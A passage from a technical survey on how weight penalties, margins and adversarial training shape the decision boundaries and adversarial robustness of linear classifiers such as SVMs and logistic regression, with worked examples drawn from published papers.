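They then showed that an ordinary hinge-loss SVM has exactly this solution when λ is at least ½R², where R is the length of the longest input. The proof starts from an existing bound of 1/√(2λ) on an SVM's weight norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of every score to R/√(2λ), which is at most 1 for such λ. Every point therefore lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, and the flat part doesn't affect the solution.

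For 28 × 28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, R can't exceed 28, so λ = 392 is always enough to reach the threshold. Past the threshold, doubling λ halves the weights but doesn't move the boundary. Shrinking the weights further therefore adds no protection, just as rescaling a finished classifier doesn't.

The softplus loss has no such threshold. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, as λ grows, its weight vector approaches the same direction, and that this holds for any twice-differentiable loss in a broad family. They compared the learned weights with a vector of the same length pointing in the limiting direction. The learned weights have the lower softplus loss, but near zero the softplus and straight-line losses are almost the same, so the two vectors can't differ much in direction. Their bound on the difference, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors,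 shrinks in proportion to the weight norm.

Galloway and colleagues instead penalise the plain norm. With equal classes and small weights, the penalised loss is α + (λ − β·d_adv)‖w‖, which has no minimum at a small positive norm. If λ is greater than β times the largest adversarial distance of any boundary, the best weights are all zero, which leaves no classifier. If λ is smaller, the weights grow until the curvature of the loss stops them. The softplus loss therefore gives small weights and a boundary near the limit only when λ is just below the threshold, whereas with the squared norm it does so for every sufficiently large λ.

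### Equal influence and mislabelled points

Tanay and Griffin's working hypothesis is that boundaries end up close to the data by overfitting noisy training points. When the norm is large, a mislabelled point deep inside the other class has a large loss, and the boundary may move a long way to reduce it. In the small-norm limit, all n training points have the same influence on the average loss, so a single wrong label has little effect when n is large.

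Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that if each label has the same probability ρ of being flipped, the expected value of y·x is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ but keeps its direction. With 20% of labels flipped, the weights are 40% shorter on average and the expected boundary doesn't move.

They tested this on a two-dimensional problem that other researchers had designed to defeat standard losses under label noise. In each of 125 trials, they trained classifiers on 800 examples with a negligible weight penalty and tested them on 1,000. With correct labels, neither the hinge loss nor the unhinged loss produced any errors. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the hinge loss produced an average error rate of 42%, while the unhinged loss still produced no errors.

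This is evidence that the limiting boundary resists label noise, which is different from resisting perturbations of the inputs. The boundary can also be less accurate when the labels are good. On one of the real datasets in the same paper, the unhinged loss gave 19% errors with no label noise, compared with 5% for the hinge loss. Points near the boundary are often the most informative about where it should go, but a straight-line loss gives them no extra weight.

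### Where the bias ends up

The adversarial distance determines the direction of the weight vector but barely constrains the bias. When the classes are equal in size, shifting the boundary one unit towards one class reduces the signed distance of each point in that class by one and increases that of each point in the other class by one, so the mean stays the same. Tanay and Griffin note that this is why their SVMs had very high training and test errors under the strongest penalties, for example on 1s versus 8s at λ = 10 million.

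Once all the points are on the sloping part of the hinge loss, the average loss is the same for a range of biases, including some that put every training point on one side of the boundary. The softplus loss avoids this problem because of its small z²/8 term. With equal classes, the average of z² is lowest when the boundary passes through the mean of all the training inputs, which is halfway between the two class means. Logistic regression with a strong penalty therefore has a sensible boundary in this case, even though the straight-line formula doesn't determine it.

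Classes of unequal size cause a worse problem if the bias has no penalty. Suppose 60% of the training points have the label +1. Moving the boundary one unit away from them raises the signed distance of 60% of the points and lowers that of the other 40%, so the adversarial distance rises by 0.2. It can rise without limit as the boundary moves farther away. The straight-line formula eventually fails because the bias makes the scores large, but by then every input may be on the same side of the boundary.

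For logistic regression, the bias approaches ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 as the weights go to zero. At a weight norm of 0.01, the boundary is about 40 units from the mean of the data. Two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 units apart, so the classifier labels every image +1. Its adversarial distance is about 8. An adversary can't fool it within the allowed pixel range, but it mislabels 40% of the training images.

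Mignacco and colleagues found the same effect in a model where each class is a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. For the square loss with unequal classes, the error rate under a very strong penalty settles at the share of the smaller class, even when that share is 49.999%. With exactly equal classes, a strong penalty instead gives the lowest error rate any method could achieve from the same data, in the limit of infinitely many samples and features. Finite samples behave as if the classes were slightly unequal, so Mignacco and colleagues recommend tuning λ, for example by cross-validation, instead of making it as large as possible.

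Van Rooyen and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the bias, and they note that their hinge-loss result also holds if the penalty covers the bias. They cite earlier work showing that the limiting boundary of an SVM with an unpenalised bias depends on the data distribution.

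## How the boundary turns as the weight penalty grows

When the weights are small, training favours the boundary with the greatest adversarial distance. If the two classes have the same number of training points, that boundary is perpendicular to the line between the class means. As the penalty weakens, the boundary turns away from this position, and on separable data it ends up as the maximum-margin boundary.

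### The tilting angle

Let i be the mean of the training inputs with label −1 and j the mean of those with label +1. Write ŵ for w/‖w‖ and b′ for b/‖w‖. The signed distances average ŵ·j + b′ over the positive class and −(ŵ·i + b′) over the negative class. If the classes are balanced, each contributes half of the overall mean, so

d_adv = ½(ŵ·j + b′) − ½(ŵ·i + b′) = ½ ŵ·(j − i).

The bias cancels. Since ŵ has length 1, its dot product with j − i is the length of j − i times the cosine of the angle between them, which gives the formula in Tanay and Griffin's 2018 article:

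d_adv = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ.

The tilting angle θ is measured from the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. This vector points along j − i. The nearest-centroid classifier has a tilting angle of zero, and its adversarial distance is half the distance between the means, the largest possible for any boundary. At 60° the adversarial distance is half as large, and at 90° it is zero. If a boundary tilts almost to 90° and still classifies nearly every training point correctly, it must therefore pass very close to most of them.

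*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a separate reason for measuring vulnerability by this angle. Suppose a boundary has no adversarial examples, meaning that the mirror image of every input across the boundary is a genuine member of the other class. Mirroring then maps each class onto the other, so it also maps one class mean onto the other. Only the nearest-centroid boundary does that, so any boundary without adversarial examples must be the nearest-centroid boundary. However, the nearest-centroid boundary can also have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin treat it as the least vulnerable boundary in every case, but this is a choice of measure that they don't prove.

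### Tilting to fit one noisy point

Their explanation of why boundaries tilt starts from a training set with a single noisy point. Suppose the positive points lie on the horizontal axis from 1 to 3, and the negative points from −3 to −1. The vertical axis separates them and is 1 to 3 units from every point. Now add a noisy point at (2, 0.1) with the label −1. It sits just above the positive points, so no vertical line can separate it from them, but a nearly horizontal line through the narrow gap beneath it can.

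The smallest weights that give every point a functional margin of at least 1 are (1, −30), with a bias of zero. The weight vector has turned by 88°, and the ordinary points are 0.03 to 0.1 units from the boundary, thirty times closer than before. The classifier labels every training point correctly, but a tiny vertical push changes its prediction for any ordinary point.

The second weight has to be large because the noisy point differs from its neighbours by only 0.1 in that feature. The weights (1, 0) don't fit the noisy point, which then has a hinge loss of 3 and adds 0.003 to the average over 1,000 points. Fitting it removes that 0.003 but raises the squared norm from 1 to 901. The untilted boundary therefore has a lower penalised loss than the one that fits the noisy point whenever λ is above about 0.000003. Partly tilted boundaries lie between these two, so the boundary turns gradually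 as λ falls.

Tilting does so much damage because it can leave the predictions almost unchanged. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. If that direction is at right angles to the line between the class means, the same turn reduces the adversarial distance by 84%. If the data don't vary at all in that direction, the turn changes no predictions, but it can't improve the fit to the training data either.

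They also trained SVMs on artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new data. An SVM with a suitable penalty misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a tilting angle of 2.9°. A hard-margin SVM fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and had a tilting angle of 87.3°. By the cosine formula, its adversarial distance was less than 5% of the maximum. A hard-margin SVM maximises the smallest distance between the training images and the boundary, and doing so here brought the boundary very close to the average image.

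Some tilting can be useful, because the nearest-centroid classifier uses only the class means, and a classifier that also accounts for how the features vary may make fewer errors. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish tilting that improves accuracy from tilting beyond the angle of the most accurate classifier. Beyond that angle, a less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate.

The penalty also has to be measured in the same units as the adversary's changes. If we multiply the second feature in the example by 30 before training, the noisy point moves to (2, 3) and the weights (1, −1) fit every point. Their norm is only 1.4, so the penalty hardly discourages tilting, but in the original units this is the same nearly horizontal boundary. Tanay and Griffin had this problem with 3s and 7s when they normalised each pixel separately before training. The tilting angle in the original pixel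 space was 85.5°, even with the penalty that gave the best accuracy.

### Following the SVM from a strong penalty to none

Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004), in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, gave an algorithm that computes the SVM solution for every penalty strength. It shows exactly when the boundary turns. For the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², the solution has the form

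w = (1/(2λn)) Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where each training point has an influence αᵢ between 0 and 1. The influence is 1 if the point's functional margin is below 1, and 0 if it is above 1. Only a point with a margin of exactly 1 can have a value in between. Because the bias carries no penalty, the influences must also add up to the same total in both classes.

A point is inside the margin if its functional margin is below 1. The edges of the margin lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary on either side. When λ is very large, every point is inside the margin. With balanced classes, every influence is then 1 and the formula reduces to

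w = (j − i)/(4λ).

This is the same centroid direction that van Rooyen and colleagues found for SVMs without a bias. As λ falls, the weight vector gets longer without turning, and the margin narrows until it reaches an outermost point of each class at the same moment. (The short conference version of Hastie and colleagues' paper prints that all points start in the set O, for "outside the margin". By its own definitions this should be I, for "inside".)

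From then on the boundary can turn. A point that reaches the edge of the margin stays there while its influence falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to the change in λ. It then drops out, though it can come back later. In Hastie and colleagues' experience, the number of such events was about four to six times the size of the smaller class, so with thousands of training points the path has many small bends.

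Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, give a threshold for λ that guarantees the exact centroid direction on any dataset. For balanced classes, and in the notation used here, any λ above D²/8 is enough, where D is the largest distance between two points of opposite classes. For 28 × 28 images with pixels between 0 and 1, D can't exceed 28, so any λ above 98 is enough. This threshold is a quarter of the 392 that follows from van Rooyen and colleagues' bound, and it holds even when the bias is unpenalised.

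At the other end of the path, the SVM on separable data becomes the hard-margin SVM. Carmichael and Marron show that this happens before the penalty reaches zero, for every λ below G²/(4n), where G is the gap between the classes, or twice the distance from the hard-margin boundary to the nearest data point. If the data are not separable, Hastie and colleagues' path ends at a boundary with the lowest possible total hinge loss.

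Logistic regression reaches the maximum-margin boundary only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003) that both losses have this limit on separable data. Suppose two separating boundaries have smallest distances m₁ and m₂, with m₁ larger, and the same weight norm t. The total loss of the first is at most n·f(t·m₁), since every point has a margin of at least t·m₁. The total loss of the second is at least f(t·m₂), the loss on its nearest point. For the softplus loss, the ratio of f(t·m₂) to f(t·m₁) grows roughly like e^(t(m₁ − m₂)), so it eventually exceeds n as t grows. The first boundary then has the lower total loss, however the other points are arranged. This always happens as λ goes to zero, because the norm grows without limit. The argument depends on how fast the loss falls. For a loss such as 1/z, the ratio stays at m₁/m₂,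 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Four points that rank the boundaries both ways

Strong penalties look good with the noisy point, but they can look worse on a training set without noise. For example, if the positive points are (1, 0) and (1, 4) and the negative points are (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), the class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the centroid direction is (1, 2). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which makes the vertical axis the boundary.

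Under a strong penalty, the SVM's weights are (1, 2)/(2λ). The outer points have a functional margin of 9/(2λ), which is at most 1 as long as λ is at least 4.5. Below 4.5 the outer points sit on the edge of the margin and the weights are (λ + 4, 4λ − 1)/(17λ), until they reach (1, 0) at λ = 0.25. After that they stop changing. With the bias at zero throughout, the path looks like this:

| λ | Weights | Weight norm | Tilting angle | Mean distance | Smallest distance |
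|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0.06, 0.11) | 0.12 | 0° | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 4.5 | (0.11, 0.22) | 0.25 | 0° | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.21) | 0.27 | 14° | 2.17 | 0.65 |
| 1 | (0.29, 0.18) | 0.34 | 32° | 1.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | (0.53, 0.12) | 0.54 | 51° | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 or less | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 63° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each step towards smaller weights either raises the mean distance and lowers the smallest distance, or leaves both unchanged. Carmichael and Marron's threshold of 0.25 for the hard-margin end is exact here, but their threshold of 8.5 for the centroid end is conservative.

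Which classifier is harder to fool depends on how far the adversary can move the points. With perturbations of up to ε = 0.5, the maximum-margin boundary has a robust accuracy of 100%, while the centroid boundary has 50% because the two inner points are 0.45 units from it. With ε = 1.5, the maximum-margin boundary drops to 0% because all four points are 1 unit from it. The centroid boundary still has 50% because the two outer points are 4.02 units from it. These outer points account for the whole gain in mean distance.

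The smallest distance can be misleading too. In the noisy example, it is 0.03 for the tilted boundary and −2 for the untilted one, because the noisy point is 2 units on the wrong side of the untilted boundary. The tilted boundary does better on this measure, but with ε = 0.1 its robust accuracy is 0%, while the untilted boundary still classifies every ordinary point correctly.

### Large weights from training without a penalty

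If small weights were what makes a linear classifier hard to fool, then letting the weights grow forever should be about the worst thing one could do. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed what happens instead. They studied gradient descent on the logistic loss with no weight penalty. On almost all separable datasets, the weights after t steps are

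w(t) = ŵ_mm log t + a bounded remainder,

where ŵ_mm stands for the weights of the hard-margin SVM. The norm goes to infinity, and the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction.

As with a vanishing penalty, this happens because the nearest points increasingly dominate the loss as the weights grow, and new steps combine only those points. The remainder still depends on the early steps, but it stays bounded while the first term grows.

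If the weights and bias start at zero, the loss has the same slope at every training point, so with balanced classes the first step goes exactly in the centroid direction. A long unpenalised run therefore begins in the same direction as an SVM with a very strong penalty and ends in the same direction as one with a very weak penalty. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that, for a wide class of losses, if either the training path or the path traced by weakening the penalty settles on a direction, the other settles on the same one. The two paths may still differ before then.

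After t training steps, the gap between the boundary's direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Someone who stops training when the loss looks negligible may therefore have a boundary whose margin is well below the maximum.

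The four points show that a smaller weight norm does not always make a linear classifier harder to fool. The theorem that Faghri and colleagues use for the exponential loss implies that the gradient descent boundary approaches the vertical axis on these points. The SVM with λ = 0.25 has that same boundary, with a weight norm of 1. The norm grows without bound under gradient descent and is fixed for the SVM, yet in the limit an adversary needs the same perturbations to fool either classifier. Both boundaries are also farther from their nearest points than the centroid boundary, which has a weight norm of 0.25 or less.

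The result doesn't refute Tanay and Griffin, because it concerns the smallest distance from the boundary to an image, and they care about the mean distance. On their corrupted images, unpenalised gradient descent would approach the same badly tilted boundary as the hard-margin SVM. That boundary would maximise the smallest distance, but the distance would still be tiny.

Soudry and colleagues also point out that the loss on held-out data can rise while the boundary improves and the error rate falls. This happens because a maximum-margin boundary usually still misclassifies some new inputs, and the logistic loss on those inputs grows in proportion to the weight norm. A practitioner watching only the loss might wrongly conclude that the large weights are making the classifier worse.

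The result requires separable data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that the data is guaranteed to be separable when the training inputs are linearly independent. Linear independence requires at least as many features as training inputs, but the usual experiments use thousands of digit images with only 784 pixels each. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues stretched one feature of a small artificial dataset by a factor of 20 and trained on it with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes through the data, the boundary had not approached the maximum-margin one, whereas plain gradient descent was moving toward it.

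### Why strong penalties spoil the bias

So far the bias b has been zero, but when the penalty is strong, an SVM's bias can take worse values without raising the penalised loss. On the four points, when λ is at least 4.5, every b between −(1 − 4.5/λ) and 1 − 4.5/λ gives the same penalised loss. This range contains only b = 0 at λ = 4.5, but at λ = 18 it runs from −0.75 to 0.75. The scores without the bias then lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so with b = 0.75 the classifier labels all four points +1 and gets half of them wrong.

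If the classes differ in size, the bias is no longer free to take a good value. Suppose we add a fifth point, labeled +1, at (1, 2), the mean of the positive class, so that neither class mean moves. The influences must still add up to the same total in both classes. Under a strong penalty both negative points have an influence of 1, so the influences of the three positive points must add up to 2. The points (1, 0) and (1, 2) have an influence of 1 each, and the farthest point, (1, 4), has none. The weight vector then points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of (1, 0) and (1, 2), in the direction (2, 3) instead of (1, 2). Carmichael and Marron call this a cropped mean difference. The tilting angle is only 7°, so the direction is still reasonable.

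The bias is not penalized. The point (1, 4) has no influence only if its functional margin is at least 1, however small the weights are. When the weights are tiny, only the bias can make the margin that large, so b approaches 1 as λ grows. For λ above 5.6, every optimal bias puts all five points on the positive side. At λ = 20, the boundary is more than 23 units from the origin, although no training point is more than about 4.1 units from it.

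Carmichael and Marron call this margin bounce and prove that it happens on every unbalanced dataset once the penalty is strong enough, even if the classes differ in size by only one point. With exactly balanced classes it may or may not happen, and they leave open what decides it.

This can also distort the choice of λ. Cross-validation trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and random parts of a balanced dataset are usually slightly unbalanced. In a balanced example with 40 points, Carmichael and Marron found that the cross-validation error rose sharply under strong penalties while the training and test errors stayed low. Someone choosing λ by cross-validation would have rejected those penalties because of a bias that the final classifier didn't have.

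They propose keeping the weights and resetting the bias so that the boundary passes halfway between the two class means, calculated with each point weighted by its influence. For the five points, these means are (1, 1) and (−1, −2). The new boundary classifies all five correctly, although (−1, 0) is only 0.14 units from it. They tested the repair on artificial data with 100 features and classes of 51 and 50 points, choosing the penalty by cross-validation each time. Over 200 repetitions, the average test error was 25.95% with the usual bias and 24.80% with the new one. The nearest-centroid classifier, the ideal form of classifier for those data, averaged 23.95%.

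An SVM with a very strong penalty may therefore have a good weight vector even when its error rate is high. Resetting the bias is an easy way to check, since it requires no retraining.

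## Weight penalties compared with training on worst-case inputs

The hard-margin SVM keeps every training point at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, but it exists only for separable data. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) identifies the particular adversary that a weight penalty still protects against when the classes overlap.

### An adversary with a shared budget

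Suppose an adversary sees the classifier and may then move each training point xᵢ by some rᵢ, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. If the data are not separable, then for every w and b

max Σ max(1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ + rᵢ), 0) = Σ max(1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ), 0) + c‖w‖,

where the outer maximum on the left runs over all the moves the adversary may make. The left side is the worst total hinge loss the adversary can cause. The right side is the ordinary total plus a penalty on the weight norm. Since the two sides are equal for every classifier, the same classifier minimises both. If the moves are measured in a norm other than the Euclidean one, ‖w‖ becomes the dual norm.

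The proof has two steps. The first shows that the adversary can add at most c‖w‖ to the total hinge loss. Moving a point by rᵢ lowers its functional margin by at most ‖w‖‖rᵢ‖, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. The lengths of the moves sum to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖.

The second step is to find an attack that adds exactly this much. Because the data are not separable, every boundary leaves at least one point on the wrong side, where the hinge loss slopes. If the adversary uses the whole budget to push that point directly away from the boundary, its functional margin falls by c‖w‖ and its loss rises by the same amount.

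For example, if a classifier has weight norm 1 and three training points lie at signed distances of 3, 1 and −0.5 from its boundary, the total hinge loss is 1.5. With a budget of 1, the adversary can push the misclassified point to −1.5 and raise the total to 2.5. Moving the farthest point instead would only bring it from 3 to 2, where its loss is still zero.

Xu and colleagues prove the theorem for a family of rules about how the adversary may divide the budget. The penalty is the same if the adversary may move only one point, by c.

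On separable data, some classifiers give every point a functional margin above 1. The adversary must then use part of the allowed perturbation to reduce the margin to 1 before the hinge loss rises, so c‖w‖ overstates the increase in loss. If some boundary is more than c from every training point, making its weights large enough reduces the worst-case loss to zero, so training against the adversary gives no reason to keep the weights small. If c is larger than the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest training point, the penalised and adversarial problems still have the same solution.

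### What the budget does and doesn't cover

The budget covers the training set as a whole, so the penalty is not a guarantee for each input. Dividing the formula by the number of points n gives the average hinge loss plus μ‖w‖, where μ = c/n is the average budget per point. With 6,000 images and μ = 0.05, the total budget is 300. That is enough to move every image by 0.05 or a single image by 300, which is more than ten times the greatest possible distance between two MNIST images.

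The worst attack in the proof causes no new errors, because it moves a point that the classifier already gets wrong. An adversary who wanted errors would instead move correctly classified points that are close to the boundary. The theorem also limits the errors this adversary can cause. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the number of errors after the attack is at most the total hinge loss plus c‖w‖. In the example this limit is 2.5, and the adversary can reach two errors by moving the point at distance 1 onto the boundary. But a classifier that minimises the limit may not minimise the number of errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) is about this mismatch between training losses and the worst-case error rate.

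The same paper cites conditions under which the equivalence extends to the logistic loss. The adversary may split a training point and move only a fraction of it, with a limit μ on the average distance moved (the Wasserstein distance between the old data and the new). Without splitting, the adversary always adds less than c‖w‖ to the total softplus loss, because softplus is always less steep than the sloped part of the hinge. With splitting, the adversary can move a tiny share η of the data by μ/η. Softplus is almost straight far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so this raises the average loss by nearly μ‖w‖, and the increase approaches μ‖w‖ as η shrinks. This argument holds even if the classes don't overlap.

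Xu and colleagues also prove a result about new inputs, but only for ordinary ones, not adversarial ones. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set, pairing each test input with a training input that has the same label and lies within a fixed distance. The weight penalty accounts for the differences within pairs, and the share of test inputs left unpaired goes to zero as the sample grows. This proves that regularized SVMs generalize given enough data. The proof can require a lot of data because it divides the input space into small cells and needs the training and test sets to fill them in similar proportions. For images with 784 pixels and a pairing distance of 1, there are about 28 intervals per pixel, or 28^784 cells.

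Their theorem also extends to kernel SVMs, which are linear only after the inputs are transformed. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, object that the adversary in the kernel version moves the transformed points, whereas a real attacker changes the inputs. They also note that Xu and colleagues ran no experiments on robustness.

### Plain norm and squared norm

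The theorem gives a penalty on the plain norm, while most SVM software penalises its square. Both problems are convex, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, the two are equivalent after a change of coefficient. Weights that solve the squared problem with coefficient λ also solve the plain one with

μ = 2λ‖w‖.

An SVM with a squared penalty therefore has an implied budget. When the penalty is strong and the classes are balanced, the learned norm is d_adv/(2λ), where d_adv is the adversarial distance, so the implied average budget equals d_adv. In this regime, a larger λ shrinks the weights but doesn't increase the budget, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the boundary stops moving.

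With the plain norm, by contrast, the best weights are exactly zero once μ exceeds the largest adversarial distance of any boundary, and the theorem gives a reason. With balanced classes, this threshold is half the distance between the class means, so an adversary that can move each point that far can make the means coincide, and then no weight vector does better than zero.

For the four points from the previous section, (1, 0) and (1, 4) against (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), the weight norm under the plain norm jumps from about 0.25 straight to zero as μ rises past 2.24.

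### Giving every point its own budget

Adversarial training lets the adversary move every training point by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. Against a linear classifier, the worst Euclidean move lowers each functional margin by ε‖w‖. Galloway and colleagues write the resulting loss as

f(‖w‖(y·d(x) − ε)).

A weight penalty changes ‖w‖, which stretches the loss curve. Adversarial training instead shifts the data by ε towards the wrong side of the curve. The three points at distances 3, 1 and −0.5 illustrate the difference. The table gives each point's share of the total slope of the softplus loss, which determines how much it influences the boundary:

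| Weight norm | ε | Distance 3 | Distance 1 | Distance −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

A moderate shift gives influence to the points near the boundary but not to the distant one. A shift of 4 gives all three points the same influence, much as a very small weight norm does (last two rows). But with ε = 4, every point counts as misclassified, and the average loss is roughly ‖w‖(ε − d_adv). Since ε is larger than d_adv, training can lower this loss by shrinking the weights, and it will shrink them to zero if no boundary has an adversarial distance above ε. For balanced classes, the threshold for ε is again half the distance between the class means.

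Galloway and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is limited to small perturbations, while weight decay stays stable at any strength. The first claim is correct for linear models. The second is correct if the penalty is the squared norm, but the formula in their paper uses the unsquared norm, which also drives the weights to zero at a finite strength.

Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative, because allowing every point to move by c permits a total movement of nc. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a weight penalty is more "worst case" than adversarial training. They appear to disagree about which method is more cautious, but they are comparing different budgets. Separate budgets are the harsher test if each point may move by the whole of c. If the total is nε in both cases, the shared budget is harsher, because the adversary can still move every point by ε but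 can also concentrate the movement where it does the most harm.

An attack that moves each training point by up to ε raises the average hinge loss by at most ε‖w‖. The share of training points it can get misclassified is at most the original average hinge loss plus ε‖w‖. A classifier with a low hinge loss and a small norm therefore has a robust accuracy guarantee at a fixed ε, though only on the training set.

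### When the L1 term switches off

Under L∞, the adversary changes every feature by up to ε and the functional margin falls by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training then minimises the average of

f(y·s(x) − ε‖w‖₁).

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with ordinary L1 weight decay, which minimises the average of f(y·s(x)) plus λ‖w‖₁. Both methods use the same norm, but adversarial training puts it inside the loss. They argued that the penalty can therefore disappear once the model is confident enough, because the softplus curve is flat there and subtracting a little from the margin barely changes the loss. L1 decay is added outside the loss, so it keeps pushing the weights toward zero however good the margins are.

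The point P = (3, 4), with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, shows when the penalty switches off. The L1 norm of w is 7, so an attack with ε = 1 reduces the margin to 13. The slope of the softplus loss there is about 0.000002, so the penalty is effectively off. With ε = 3 the margin is −1 and the slope is 0.73, so the penalty is mostly on. P is 20/7 ≈ 2.86 from the boundary in L∞ distance, and the penalty can switch off only if ε is smaller than that.

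Goodfellow and colleagues knew that this wasn't guaranteed, and wrote that adversarial training makes underfitting worse when the model already underfits. Galloway and colleagues think underfitting is usual for a linear model with a medium or large ε. By their account, a randomly initialised model starts on the linear part of the loss, where ε‖w‖₁ acts like a penalty added outside the loss. The weights shrink and the predictions become less confident, which keeps the model on the linear part. By the time it leaves, few weights are still nonzero, and training makes large changes to those few.

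For digit images, ε has a simple limit. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing each by up to 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. A 3 and a 7 can then become the same input, so no classifier can do better under attack than one that ignores its input. Galloway and colleagues found that training failed at ε = 0.5 and also attributed this to the classes overlapping.

They also warn, more strongly, that with a large ε the model may learn to prefer wrong predictions, because these take it off the flat part of the loss and help shrink the weights. This is harder to accept. A large ε does lead to a useless classifier, but if the attack uses the true labels, a model that prefers wrong predictions can't be the optimum. The softplus loss is convex, so any classifier whose average functional margin is negative has a higher loss under attack than one with all its weights and its bias at zero.

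They suggest reducing ε during training and setting it separately for each example, based on the example's distance from its class mean. They count the extra settings as a reason to prefer weight decay, which has only one.

### Robust SVMs with a weight penalty

Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, study a classifier that has both a weight penalty and a separate budget ρᵢ for each training point. It minimises

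½‖w‖² + C Σ max(1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ) + ρᵢ‖w‖, 0).

Without a bias term, there is provably a single best w. Each training point has an influence αᵢ between 0 and C, and v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. In an ordinary SVM, w equals v. In the robust version, w points in the same direction as v but is shorter by Σ αᵢρᵢ, or is zero if that sum is at least the length of v.

When the penalty is strong, every influence equals C, so v is the same vector with or without the adversary. The budgets then shorten w without changing its direction, even if they differ from point to point. Adding Euclidean adversarial training to a very strong squared penalty therefore has no benefit, and if the budgets are too large, it may shrink w to zero and leave no classifier.

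At the other extreme, suppose the data are separable, the penalty is weak and every point has the same budget ρ. Each point must keep a functional margin of at least 1 after the attack, so its distance from the boundary must be at least ρ + 1/‖w‖. Minimising the norm still selects the maximum-margin boundary, but with larger weights. For example, the maximum-margin boundary for P and Q = (1, 1) is 1.80 units from each point. Its weight norm is 0.55 without an adversary and 1.25 with ρ = 1.

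So Euclidean adversarial training can change the boundary only between these two extremes. Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to make training faster. Points whose margin is certain to exceed 1 after the attack don't affect the solution, so an algorithm can discard them early. This made training up to 19 times faster on a breast cancer dataset and up to 10 times faster on a spam dataset. They didn't test the classifiers against attacks.

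### Gradient descent on the adversarial loss

Without a weight penalty, gradient descent on ordinary logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary while the weights grow without bound. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove a counterpart for L∞ adversarial training. They assume that some boundary through the origin (they use no bias) still separates the classes after every point has moved by up to ε in each feature. Gradient descent then approaches the boundary whose Euclidean distance to the nearest shifted point is greatest. Their proof works for any constant step size, whereas an earlier one needed step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

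If we centre P and Q at (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5), this boundary has weight direction (1 − ε, 1.5 − ε) for any ε below 1. With ε = 0 it is the perpendicular bisector, whose L∞ distance from the points is 1.30. With ε = 0.5 the direction is (0.5, 1) and the distance is 1.33. From ε = 1 up to 1.5 it is the horizontal line, which has the largest possible L∞ distance, 1.50. Training on larger perturbations turns the boundary towards the one that is best against this adversary, and the weight norm goes to infinity for all these values of ε. If the perturbations were bounded in Euclidean distance instead, each boundary's distance from the points would fall by the same ε, and the limiting boundary wouldn't change.

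The gap between the current direction and the limit shrinks slowly, like ln ln t/ln t after t steps, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point example where it shrinks no faster. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large step size may make the loss jump around at first, but after some point it only falls, whereas in adversarial training it can rise infinitely many times. Feng and Paudice also show that for any number of steps T above a certain minimum, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size.

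The cause is the term ε‖w‖₁. Its slope depends only on the signs of the weights, so weights that should be zero keep overshooting and changing sign. Each adds a little to the L1 norm, and with enough features the total outweighs the progress on the useful weights. The proof uses an extreme dataset with a single training point and about 16T⁴ features, or 1.6 billion for T = 100. It rules out a general speed guarantee, but it doesn't show that training on 784 pixels will stall. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), which analyses stochastic gradient descent on Euclidean adversarial losses, notes that in practice adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to settings such as learning rate, training time and weight decay.

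### Results for regression

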